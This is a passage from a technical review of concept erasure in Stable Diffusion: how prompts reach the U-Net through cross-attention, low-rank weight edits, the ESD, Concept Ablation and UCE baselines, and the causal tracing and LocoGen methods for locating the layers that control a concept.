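# Locating sensitive concepts in diffusion U-Nets and suppressing them with low-rank weight edits

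## How a prompt reaches the U-Net, and what it means to erase a concept

Text-to-image diffusion models generate pictures from written descriptions. Concept erasure means changing such a model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. Researchers on erasure work mostly with Stable Diffusion, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. Its training images included naked bodies, well-known people and the work of named artists, and a user who types the right words can make the model generate any of these.

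Some erasure methods retrain large parts of the network. Locate-then-edit methods change much less. Researchers first find the part of the network that controls the concept, then change the weights of a few layers there with a low-rank update, which is the product of two thin matrices. Whether this can work depends on how the prompt enters the network.

### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) to avoid the computation required to work on pixels. An autoencoder's encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. *Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion* (2023) reports that version 1.4 turns a 512×512 colour image into a 64×64 grid with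 four channels, which reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

Training works on these latents. The training program takes the latent $z$ of an image, picks a step $t$, and mixes in random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $z_t = \alpha_t z + \sigma_t \epsilon$, with more noise and less image as $t$ grows. The U-Net, written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the noisy latent, the step number and the encoded caption $c$, and outputs an estimate of the noise. The loss is the squared error of that estimate, averaged over images, noise samples and steps:

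$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2\,\right]$$

No term in this loss refers to concepts. The U-Net learns to associate a word with a visual appearance only because the caption helps it predict the noise.

To generate an image, the sampler starts with a latent of pure noise. At each of a few dozen steps, the U-Net predicts the noise in the latent and the sampler removes a portion of it. The decoder then turns the clean latent into an image.

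The caption or prompt first passes through a text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs one vector, called a text embedding, for each token. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder together with the U-Net. Stable Diffusion 1 instead uses a fixed text encoder from CLIP, a network that other researchers had already trained to match images with captions, according to the model card of CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 3*. This encoder outputs 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. Editing the U-Net does not change these vectors.

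One more step strengthens the prompt's influence. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network to predict noise both with and without a condition, by replacing the condition with an empty one at random during training. At generation time the sampler runs both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them. In the notation that Saha, Anguluri and Gaur use in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026),

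$$\epsilon_{\text{guided}} = \epsilon_u + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_u)$$

where $\epsilon_u$ is the prediction for the empty prompt, $\epsilon_c$ the prediction for the real one and $s$ the guidance scale. Ho and Salimans wrote the same thing as $(1+w)\epsilon_c - w\epsilon_u$, with $s = 1 + w$. A typical setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5 is $s = 7.5$, the value in *Training-Free Layout Control with Cross-Attention Guidance* (2023). This matters for erasure, since guidance also multiplies leftovers. Whatever difference the word "nude" still makes to the prediction after an edit enters the image at 7.5 times its size, at every step.

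### The U-Net and its cross-attention layers

The U-Net is named for its shape. A series of down blocks shrinks the grid from 64×64 to 8×8, a middle block works at 8×8, and a series of up blocks enlarges the grid again. Skip connections pass each down block's features directly to the matching up block, preserving fine detail that would otherwise be lost at 8×8. *SD-Acc* (2025) identifies these connections as the design's distinguishing feature.

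Most blocks repeat the same sequence. A ResNet block (convolutions, plus the step number) comes first. A self-attention layer follows, in which positions in the image exchange information with one another, and then a cross-attention layer, in which image features read information from the encoded prompt. The down blocks run through this sequence twice and the up blocks three times. *P+* (2023) gives the resulting layout for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 16 cross-attention layers:

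| Grid size | Channels | Cross-attention layers, down | Middle | Up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 320 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 32×32 | 640 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 16×16 | 1,280 | 2 | – | 3 |
| 8×8 | 1,280 | – | 1 | – |

Each of these layers has a key matrix and a value matrix that act on the text embeddings. Each matrix has 768 columns and one row per channel in the layer. Across the 16 layers, these matrices have 19.2 million weights in total, which agrees with the 19 million that *Empty SPACE* (Novello and Tonello, 2026) reports for version 1.5. This is a little over 2% of the U-Net's 860 million weights.

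*SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) describes the larger Stable Diffusion XL, whose U-Net has 2.6 billion weights, no attention at the finest resolution and far more at lower resolutions. Its text vectors have 2,048 numbers each. If the pattern of two passes down and three up holds, XL has 70 cross-attention layers. Novello and Tonello put the key and value weights at 340 million, and suspect that this growth is why closed-form edits (weight changes found by solving a least-squares problem, with no training) erase less well on XL than on 1.5.

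### Keys, values and the only way in

Inside a cross-attention layer, three matrices do the work. The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the image features at each grid position into a query vector. The key matrix $W_K$ turns each token's embedding into a key, and the value matrix $W_V$ turns the same embedding into a value. Stacking these vectors as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

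where $d$ is the length of a key. For one grid position, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every key, and the softmax converts the results into positive weights that sum to one across the tokens. The output at that position is the average of the values under those weights. In the usual reading, which *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization* (2023) sets out, the weights form a map of how relevant each word is to each region of the image. Keys therefore govern where a word acts, and values govern what it contributes there.

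In Stable Diffusion 1 and 2, the U-Net has three inputs. The noisy latent enters through the first convolution, the step number through the ResNet blocks, and the text embeddings $c$ only through the products $W_K c$ and $W_V c$. If an edit gave a prompt about a naked person the same keys and values in all 16 layers as a prompt about a clothed one, the U-Net would generate the same image for both from the same starting noise, regardless of its other 840 million weights. This is the main reason so much erasure work concentrates on these two matrices.

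The argument has limits. Once the first cross-attention layer has mixed the prompt into the image features, every later layer receives some of it indirectly through its queries, so the layers do not act independently. In Stable Diffusion XL, Podell and colleagues also feed the U-Net a single summary vector of the whole prompt outside cross-attention, and changes to keys and values do not affect that vector. Finally, editing keys and values stops certain words from producing certain images, but the weights that render skin and anatomy remain, and other text may still activate them.

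### What counts as erasing a concept

The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses "concept" broadly to cover objects such as the Eiffel Tower, visual styles, abstractions such as freedom, and sensitive categories such as nudity or violence. It distinguishes concept erasure from machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Saha and colleagues instead call concept erasure a form of machine unlearning. Under either usage, erasing a concept changes which images users can generate but leaves the training history the same.

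Many methods erase a concept by redirecting its prompts to a different one. The concept to erase is called the target concept, and the harmless concept that its prompts should produce instead is called the anchor concept. For example, the target might be "a painting by Van Gogh" and the anchor "a painting". Retained concepts are those the model should still generate as before, and collateral damage is the loss of quality or accuracy on them.

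Novello and Tonello judge erasure methods on efficacy, robustness and specificity. Efficacy means that the model no longer generates the target when prompted for it. Robustness means that the target also stays absent under unusual prompts, including adversarial prompts, which are texts or text embeddings that an attacker finds by searching for inputs that make the edited model generate the target again. Specificity means that the model can still generate everything else as before. Any one of these is easy to achieve alone, since a model that outputs grey noise for every prompt is perfectly effective and robust, and an untouched model is perfectly specific.

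It is difficult to erase a concept reliably while preserving the others. Saha and colleagues report that stronger edits erase the target more reliably but degrade other concepts, starting with the most closely related. For example, erasing "garbage truck" also degrades "tow truck". According to Xie and colleagues, the field assumes that concepts are at least partly disentangled inside the network, so that one can be suppressed without disturbing the rest. Locate-then-edit methods depend on this assumption more than most, because they also need the concept to be in an identifiable part of the network. The assumption is more plausible for a painter's brushwork than for nudity, because nude images share nearly all of their anatomy with ordinary pictures of people.

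### Why change the weights at all

Stable Diffusion includes a filter that checks finished images. In CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, the filter has its own folder, `safety_checker`, separate from the U-Net, the text encoder and the autoencoder. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep such a filter in place, but anyone who downloads public weights can load the model without it. Novello and Tonello make the same objection to methods that steer the sampler during generation, and to add-on modules that a user can detach. Retraining the model on cleaned data would avoid the problem, but it would be very expensive.

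The remaining option is to edit the weights themselves, which leaves no separate part to remove. Getting the concept back then takes some effort or skill, but it is still possible. An edit does not affect copies of the original model already in circulation, and a person with suitable images and hardware can train the concept back in.

### Rank, and what a low-rank edit can touch

The rank of a matrix is the number of its columns that are linearly independent, that is, that no combination of the others can produce. Equivalently, it is the smallest $r$ for which the matrix is a product $BA$, with $B$ only $r$ columns wide and $A$ only $r$ rows high. A low-rank edit is a weight change with a small $r$. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, made this the standard way to fine-tune large language models cheaply. The original matrix $W$ stays fixed, training adjusts only the two thin matrices,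 and the layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the value matrix of a cross-attention layer at 16×16 has 1,280 rows and 768 columns, or 983,040 weights. At rank 4, $B$ has 5,120 entries and $A$ has 3,072, for a total of 8,192 numbers to train, 120 times fewer than in the full matrix. Rank-4 changes to the key and value matrices of all 16 cross-attention layers would require training about 198,000 numbers.

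Users often share LoRA factors as a separate small file, so anyone can undo the edit by leaving that file out. Computing $W + BA$ once and saving the result in place of $W$ avoids this. The saved matrix has the same shape as $W$ and takes no longer to run.

Low rank also limits which inputs an edit can affect, and for erasure this may matter more than the saving in size. A rank-one change has the form $ba^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are vectors, and it adds $(a \cdot c)\,b$ to the layer's output for a text embedding $c$. An embedding at right angles to $a$ is therefore unaffected. Saha and colleagues describe a simple case in which the edit removes each value vector's component along a unit vector $e$ that belongs to the target. This weight change is $-ee^\top W_V$, which has rank one. In practice, the embeddings of related concepts are seldom at right angles, so erasing one concept still does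 some damage to others related to it. A small $r$ also does not limit the size of the change, so a rank-one edit with a long enough $b$ can wreck a layer.

A few directions may not be enough to carry a whole concept. The closest early evidence comes from adding concepts rather than removing them. *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022) taught Stable Diffusion new concepts by fine-tuning key and value matrices, then broke the weight change down into its component directions and stored only the largest. Some compression was practical, but keeping just the top 1% of singular values (the sizes of those components) made the images less like the intended subject. Forcing the change to be low-rank during training also gave poorer results than compressing it afterwards. Removing a concept may well need fewer directions than adding one in recognisable detail, though these experiments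 don't establish this.

### The common measures

Most evaluations of nudity erasure run the edited model on a set of prompts and use a detector to count the images that show nudity. The prompt set is I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) introduced. It contains 4,703 prompts from real users, some of which never mention the inappropriate content that the model then generates. The usual detector is NudeNet, which marks body parts in an image and gives each a confidence score. Its PyPI page lists 18 labels, from exposed genitalia to covered feet. Fewer detections of exposed parts mean better erasure, though the total depends on which labels and confidence threshold the researchers choose.

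Attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that bring the target concept back, and lower is better for an edited model. CLIP score measures how closely an image matches a text by comparing the vectors that CLIP assigns to each. It should stay high for retained concepts and fall for the target concept. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images using statistics of the features that an image-recognition network extracts from them. Evaluators usually compare the edited model's images for ordinary prompts with a reference set, and a lower FID means the two sets are more alike.

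## Earlier erasure methods used as baselines

Researchers who propose a new erasure method usually compare it with three methods from 2023: Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), Concept Ablation, and Unified Concept Editing (UCE). ESD and Concept Ablation train the U-Net to predict different noise when the prompt mentions the target concept. ESD has two variants, ESD-x and ESD-u, which train different weights. UCE computes new key and value matrices directly, without training.

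| Method | Weights it changes | What it needs | Protection for retained concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | Cross-attention weights | Name of the target | None in the loss |
| ESD-u | All other U-Net weights | Name of the target | None in the loss |
| Concept Ablation | Usually key and value matrices | Target and anchor prompts, about 1,000 generated images | Optional loss term for the anchor only |
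| UCE | Key and value matrices | Names of target, anchor and retained concepts | One term for each listed concept |

### ESD

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, started from the image distribution they wanted the edited model to have. Let $P^*$ be the original model's distribution over images $x$, and $c$ the target concept. The edited model should generate an image less often the more strongly the original model associates it with $c$:

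$$P(x) \propto \frac{P^*(x)}{P^*(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. By Bayes' rule, $P^*(c \mid x) = P^*(x \mid c)\,P^*(c)/P^*(x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$ removes $P^*(c)$, which does not depend on the image:

$$\nabla \log P(x) = \nabla \log P^*(x) - \eta\left[\nabla \log P^*(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P^*(x)\right]$$

A diffusion model does not output these gradients, but its noise predictions carry the same information. Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, implies that the gradient for a noisy latent equals the predicted noise times a negative factor that depends only on the step. Every term has the same factor, so it cancels. With $\epsilon^*$ for the original model's prediction, and no $c$ in the brackets where the prompt is empty, the training target is

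$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon^*(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon^*(z_t, t, c) - \epsilon^*(z_t, t)\right]$$

The loss is the squared difference between this target and the edited model's prediction for $c$, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes it out.

The target is classifier-free guidance with a negative scale, $s = -\eta$. The term in square brackets is the difference the concept makes to the predicted noise. When Gandikota and colleagues amplified this difference tenfold and decoded it into an image, they could recognise the concept's style and patterns. At $\eta = 1$, training reverses the difference, and guidance then magnifies the reversed difference during generation.

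Training takes 1,000 steps. At each step, the edited model partly denoises a latent under the target prompt. A frozen copy of the original model predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the target prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the program combines the two predictions into the training target above. The user supplies only the concept's name.

This simplicity has drawbacks. The loss has no term for retained concepts, which *CRCE* (2025) identifies as ESD's key limitation. It also specifies what to move away from but not what to generate instead, and *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for often replacing the target with something completely unrelated. In other cases ESD removes only part of the target. Gandikota and colleagues found that erasing "church" could remove the crosses but leave the building.

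The choice of $\eta$ therefore matters a good deal. In their tests on nudity, $\eta = 1$ removed 83% of cases and lowered a classifier's accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%. These figures were 88% and 14% at $\eta = 3$, and 92% and 34% at $\eta = 10$, so the last 4 percentage points of erasure came with by far the largest loss of accuracy.

The choice of which weights to train also controls the damage. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, and ESD-u trains only the rest of the U-Net (the "u" stands for unconditional). Gandikota and colleagues justified the split by comparing two similar pictures of a car, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car only when the word was in the prompt, while self-attention contributed in both cases.

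After ESD-x erased Van Gogh, his style disappeared mainly from images whose prompts named him. ESD-u also removed parts of his style from images in the style of other artists. This wider effect is unwanted when erasing a painter's style but helps when erasing nudity, since many of the I2P prompts that lead to nude images never mention nudity. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" therefore recommends ESD-x for artistic styles and ESD-u for nudity.

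ESD-x does, however, partly generalise to synonyms of the training prompt. In one test, it was used to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady". When prompted with the tower's usual name, the original model drew it in 79 of 100 images, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average.

Later papers sometimes confuse ESD-x and ESD-u. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) describes ESD-u as training all parameters, and one passage of the UCE paper describes ESD-u as training only cross-attention, which is the definition of ESD-x. A result labelled "ESD" is hard to interpret unless the paper states which weights were trained.

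### Concept Ablation

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues, 2023) replaces the target concept with an anchor concept that the user chooses. The anchor is similar to the target or broader than it, for example "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat. Training makes the model respond to target prompts as it would to anchor prompts.

Formally, the aim is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the original model's images for the anchor and the edited model's images for the target. A diffusion model generates an image through a chain of small random steps. Each step follows a normal distribution with a fixed variance, and its mean is a linear function of the latent and the predicted noise. For two such distributions the divergence depends only on the squared distance between their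 means, so the whole expression reduces to a difference between noise predictions. With $c$ for the target prompt and $c'$ for the anchor prompt, the loss is

$$L_{\text{model}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,w_t\,\big\|\,\text{sg}[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c')] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\,\big\|^2\,\right]$$

where $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the step. The operator sg (stop-gradient) makes training treat the anchor prediction as a constant, so that only the target prediction moves. Strictly, the anchor prediction should come from a frozen copy of the original model. Kumari and colleagues took it from the edited model instead, to avoid holding two large networks in memory, on the assumption that the model's behaviour on the anchor changes little during training.

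They also tried a simpler loss, which trains the model in the ordinary way on target prompts paired with anchor images ("a photo of Grumpy Cat" with a picture of another cat). It converged more slowly and was no better for related concepts, so they used the prediction-matching loss in their main experiments.

The method needs more preparation than ESD but no real images. For Grumpy Cat, ChatGPT wrote 200 captions containing the word "cat", and the original model generated 1,000 images from them. Replacing "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each caption gave the target prompts. Reducing the set to 200 images made results on related concepts only slightly worse, and increasing it to 10,000 did not improve the results. Erasing one concept with 100 training steps took about three minutes on two GPUs.

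Kumari and colleagues compared three sets of weights to train: the key and value matrices of the U-Net, the token embeddings in the text encoder, and the entire U-Net. Training the embeddings erased objects as effectively as training the matrices, but a small spelling mistake in the prompt brought the target back. Erasure held despite such mistakes when the key and value matrices were trained, and these became the usual choice. Training the whole U-Net worked best for memorised training images.

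An optional second term applies the ordinary training loss to the anchor's own prompts and images. This helps because the target's name can contain the anchor's, as "Grumpy Cat" contains "cat", and training on one could distort the other. The term protects only the anchor. Preserving more distant concepts depends on the edit being small, and the authors observed some degradation, for example in Monet's style after they ablated Van Gogh's. *All but One* likewise criticizes the method for affecting nearby concepts.

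Erasure can also be incomplete. The ablated model still generated *The Starry Night* when the prompt gave the painting's title without the painter's name. This may be partly because the training images show only the anchor. When Kumari and colleagues trained on generated images of the target instead, the edit removed some famous paintings too but did worse on specific objects and characters.

### UCE

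Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, dispensed with training. Since a key or value matrix acts on text embeddings by simple multiplication, one can write down the outputs it should give for certain embeddings and solve for the matrix that comes closest. Let $W^{\text{old}}$ be the original matrix, $E$ the set of target embeddings $c_i$, each with an anchor $c_i'$, and $P$ the set of retained embeddings $c_j$. The new matrix $W$ minimises

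$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i'\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|^2$$

The first sum is the erase term: each target should produce the output that its anchor used to produce. The second is the preserve term: each retained concept should produce the same output as before. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives a linear equation, with the solution

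$$W = W^{\text{old}}\Big(\sum_{E} c_i' c_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^\top + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space. To guarantee this, Gandikota and colleagues added every coordinate direction to the preserve term. This adds $\lambda I$ to both brackets, where $\lambda$ is the weight on these directions and $I$ is the identity matrix. Novello and Tonello write this addition as a separate third term of the objective and point out that it also helps preservation, since it keeps $W$ close to $W^{\text{old}}$ in every direction.

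A little algebra shows how the edit spreads. Let $M$ be the matrix that the formula inverts, including $\lambda I$. The weight change is then

$$W - W^{\text{old}} = W^{\text{old}} \sum_{E} (c_i' - c_i)\, c_i^\top M^{-1}$$

Its rank is at most the number of target embeddings, so erasing one concept through one embedding is a rank-one edit, even though nothing in the objective asks for low rank. In the simplest case, with one target $c$, its anchor $c'$ and no retained list, the output for any other embedding $x$ changes by

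$$\frac{c \cdot x}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda}\; W^{\text{old}}(c' - c)$$

An embedding that overlaps with the target therefore moves part of the way towards the anchor. Adding $x$ to the retained list in the preserve term reduces this movement but does not eliminate it, and slightly weakens the erasure if $x$ and $c$ overlap.

UCE needs only text and takes less than a minute. Gandikota and colleagues used a general anchor such as "art" to erase an artist and an empty prompt to erase nudity. When a concept's name has several tokens, the edit aligns its last token with the anchor's last token.

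Of the three methods, only UCE lets the user list concepts to protect. It mainly protects the concepts listed, so the list may have to be long. In the UCE paper's tests, erasing 10 artists required preserving at least 500 others to leave the styles of artists on neither list nearly unchanged. In another test, which erased some of 1,000 artists and preserved the rest, general image quality held steady through 100 erasures but had collapsed by 500.

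### Use as baselines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use ESD, Concept Ablation and UCE as baselines, although many newer methods erase better. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses ESD-x, Concept Ablation and UCE, along with RECE, a 2024 method that adds a search for embeddings that bring the concept back. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses ESD and UCE for object erasure. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* mainly uses ESD-x because it harms other concepts less than ESD-u does.

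One reason to keep earlier erasure methods as baselines is that later methods build on them, so comparing the two shows how much the additions contribute. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* describes AdvUnlearn and Receler, which train against adversarial prompts, as based on ESD. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes MACE, which erases up to 100 concepts, as an extension of UCE.

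*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* keeps UCE as a baseline because it needs no retraining and works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections. Papers disagree about whether ESD can be applied to newer models. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls it fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, whose sampler follows a different noise schedule. But *FlowErase-RL* lists ESD as a baseline for models of that family, which predict a velocity instead of noise, and *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an ESD loss rewritten for velocities. The problem seems to come more from ESD's original formula than from the idea of negative guidance.

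Using common baselines also compensates for inconsistent testing between papers. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) found that, excluding nudity and similar content, the original evaluations used one prompt per concept for ESD and UCE and ten for Concept Ablation. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) say they built their software library because datasets, metrics and settings differ. The library runs twelve methods, including these three, through one procedure.

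Papers can train the same baseline with different settings, so two papers that report results for ESD can have tested noticeably different models. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, for example, trains ESD-x for 200 steps per edit at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, whereas the original ESD paper used 1,000 steps at $10^{-5}$.

### No search for the responsible layers

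All three methods choose weights by type. ESD separates cross-attention from everything else, and Concept Ablation compares editing the key and value matrices with editing the text embeddings or the full U-Net. Neither paper first examines which individual layers carry the concept.

The UCE paper comes closest to addressing localization, since it describes model editing in general as locating knowledge in a model and then changing it. However, its own method has no locating step and applies the same formula to the key and value matrices of every cross-attention layer, whether the target is a painter, a garbage truck or nudity. If a concept depends on only a few of those layers, changing the others contributes little to the erasure and may still disturb retained concepts. For this reason, LocoEdit, a later closed-form method, edits only selected layers. SalUn selects individual weights.

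## Finding the layers that control a concept

Stable Diffusion 1 feeds the prompt to all 16 of its cross-attention layers, but a given concept may depend on only a few of them. To find out which, researchers change the signal at one point while the model runs, then check whether the concept has appeared in or disappeared from the generated image. Results from two such techniques, causal tracing and LocoGen, at first seem to conflict. Causal tracing suggested that knowledge of objects and styles is spread across the whole U-Net, while LocoGen suggested that two adjacent layers can control it.

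### Causal tracing

Causal tracing adapts causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for splitting a cause's effect into the portions that pass through different intermediate variables. Earlier researchers had applied causal tracing to GPT-family language models and traced factual knowledge mainly to the middle layers' MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, the small networks that follow attention in each transformer block). Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied the technique to Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*.

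Tracing uses three runs of the model on the same caption. The clean run generates an image as usual. In the corrupted run, the researchers add Gaussian noise to the embedding of the words that name the subject, such as "Van Gogh", and the image no longer matches the caption. The restored run uses the same corrupted embedding, but at every denoising step the program replaces one layer's activations with those from the clean run. If the subject returns, the layer counts as causal. Repeating the restored run for each layer shows which layers are causal.

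CLIP score measures the recovery. For a layer $a$ and a caption $c$, the indirect effect is

$$\text{IE}(a) = \big|\,\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}(a)}, c) - \text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big|$$

The second term is the same for every layer, so Basu and colleagues compared layers by the first term alone. To set a threshold, people looked at restored images for ten prompts per attribute and marked the layers that brought the attribute back. The threshold was the lowest average CLIP score among the layers that restored the attribute for all ten prompts, and it was then applied to a larger set of captions. That set had 168 captions about objects in various places, 560 about artistic styles, 560 about colours, 56 about animals performing actions, and none about nudity or the likeness of a real person.

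The 70 U-Net layers tested included every type of layer. Causal layers were found in many parts of the network, most densely in the up blocks, and they differed between attributes. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colours or actions. Restoring a ResNet block in the down path brought back objects, and restoring the cross-attention layer in the middle block brought back actions. The other cross-attention layers had surprisingly little effect, given that text enters the U-Net only through cross-attention. ResNet blocks and self-attention layers were better at restoring the subject.

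The results for the text encoder were much simpler. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and an MLP, and only one of these 24 layers restored the image: the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject. The larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave the same result. The layer's position may explain part of this, since a repair in the first layer can affect every layer after it.

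### Diff-QuickFix

A single causal layer is a convenient place for an edit, so Basu and colleagues left the U-Net alone and changed the text encoder. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, replaces one matrix in the first self-attention layer: the output matrix, which acts on the result of the attention operation before it leaves the layer. The user supplies $N$ pairs of captions, each with a target and an anchor, for example "R2D2" and a generic robot. Let $W'$ be the original matrix and $k_i$ the vector that reaches it at the target's last token. Let $v_i$ be the output that $W'$ gives for the anchor. The new matrix $W$ minimises

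$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|W k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W'\|^2$$

UCE, which appeared at about the same time, has the same objective when its list of retained concepts is empty, so its weight change also has rank at most $N$.

The edit takes less than a second, which Basu and colleagues estimate is about 1,000 times faster than ESD or Concept Ablation. It lowered CLIP scores for the target by about as much as those methods did. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the average CLIP score between the images and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Erasing one concept from a set of ten hardly changed the CLIP scores for the others.

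To test whether the location mattered, they also applied the same edit to each of the other 11 self-attention layers. The target's CLIP score stayed high, and the example images resembled those of the unedited model. In this test, the edit worked only at the self-attention layer that tracing had identified.

Edits to the text encoder can be bypassed because they leave the U-Net unchanged. The prompt "Starry Night painting", which shares no words with "Van Gogh", got past the edit. After an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, prompts for Parisian scenery still produced the tower. Basu and colleagues warned that an optimised prompt might recover an erased concept, or that someone with the weights could retrain the text encoder. Restoring the original CLIP encoder would be even easier, since it is a separate public network.

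### LocoGen

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, first tried causal tracing on newer models and found it much less useful. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 again had one causal layer, but they found none in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, or DeepFloyd, a diffusion model that uses T5. In the U-Net, only about 5% of XL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layer.

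LocoGen, the technique they proposed instead, leaves the model intact and changes the text that a few layers receive. It works as follows:

1. Write a set of prompts that contain the attribute, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", and a matching set without it, such as "a painting".
2. Choose a window of $m$ adjacent cross-attention layers. Give these layers the text embedding of the neutral prompt, and give all other layers the embedding of the original prompt.
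3. Generate the images and average their CLIP scores against the original prompts. A low score suggests that the style or object has gone. For a fact, such as who the British monarch is, score the images against the updated answer and look for a high score.
4. Slide the window along by one layer and repeat. Keep the window with the best score.
5. Repeat the search for different values of $m$, and keep the smallest $m$ whose best window passes a chosen threshold.

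The layers in the winning window are the controlling layers. Testing only adjacent layers keeps the search manageable. Stable Diffusion XL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are about 12 million ways to choose five of them but only 66 windows of five neighbours. But LocoGen therefore can't locate a concept whose controlling layers are far apart.

The value of $m$ depends on judgement as well as on the search. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Basu and colleagues widened the window from layer 8 onwards for a Van Gogh prompt and chose $m = 2$ because the CLIP score levelled off there. For other models they searched near the value that covered a similar proportion of the layers. The table gives the first layer of each window.

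| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 ($m=2$) | 6 ($m=2$) | 6 ($m=2$) |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 ($m=2$) | 6 ($m=2$) | 6 ($m=2$) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 ($m=2$ or 3) | 8 ($m=3$) | 7 ($m=3$) |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 70 | 45 ($m=3$) | 15 ($m=5$) | 45 ($m=3$ or 5) |

Two cells have alternative values because the paper is inconsistent about them. OpenJourney is a fine-tuned model with the same architecture and windows as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues took this as a sign that the location depends more on architecture than on training data. They suggested that Stable Diffusion 2.1 has different windows because it uses a different text encoder, though its U-Net is similar.

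The paper numbers its layers in two ways, so the numbers are worth checking against the code before reuse. An appendix lists the key and value matrices separately, which gives Stable Diffusion 1.5 indices from 0 to 31. Elsewhere the paper counts 16 layers and describes a window of nine starting at layer 8, which fits only if the count starts at 1. On that count, layer 6 is the last cross-attention layer of the down path, layer 7 is the one in the middle block, and layers 8 and 9 are the first two of the up path, at 16×16. In the appendix's numbering, index 8 would be a key matrix in the down path.

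CLIP score is also a crude measure because it compares the image with the whole original prompt. A window that destroyed the house as well as Van Gogh's brushwork would count as a success. As a partial check, five raters compared 132 pairs of images, each with one image from the ordinary model and one made with altered text in the controlling layers. They rated the change from 1 (attribute not removed) to 5 (completely removed or replaced).

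The headline result is that LocoGen's layers had the intended effect in 92.58% of cases, but any rating above 1 counted. The detailed figures are less impressive, especially for style:

| Attribute | Rated 2 or more | Rated 3 or more | Rated 4 or more | Rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 90% | 64% | 38% | 14% |
| Objects | 92% | 81% | 62% | 39% |
| Facts | 100% | 96% | 87% | 59% |

About 53% of all ratings were 4 or 5, weighted by the number of prompts for each attribute. So the controlling layers clearly influence the attribute, but the rest of the network often generates much of an artistic style without them. The study used only 11 prompts, one of them listed twice, and none concerned nudity.

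### Why the two techniques disagree

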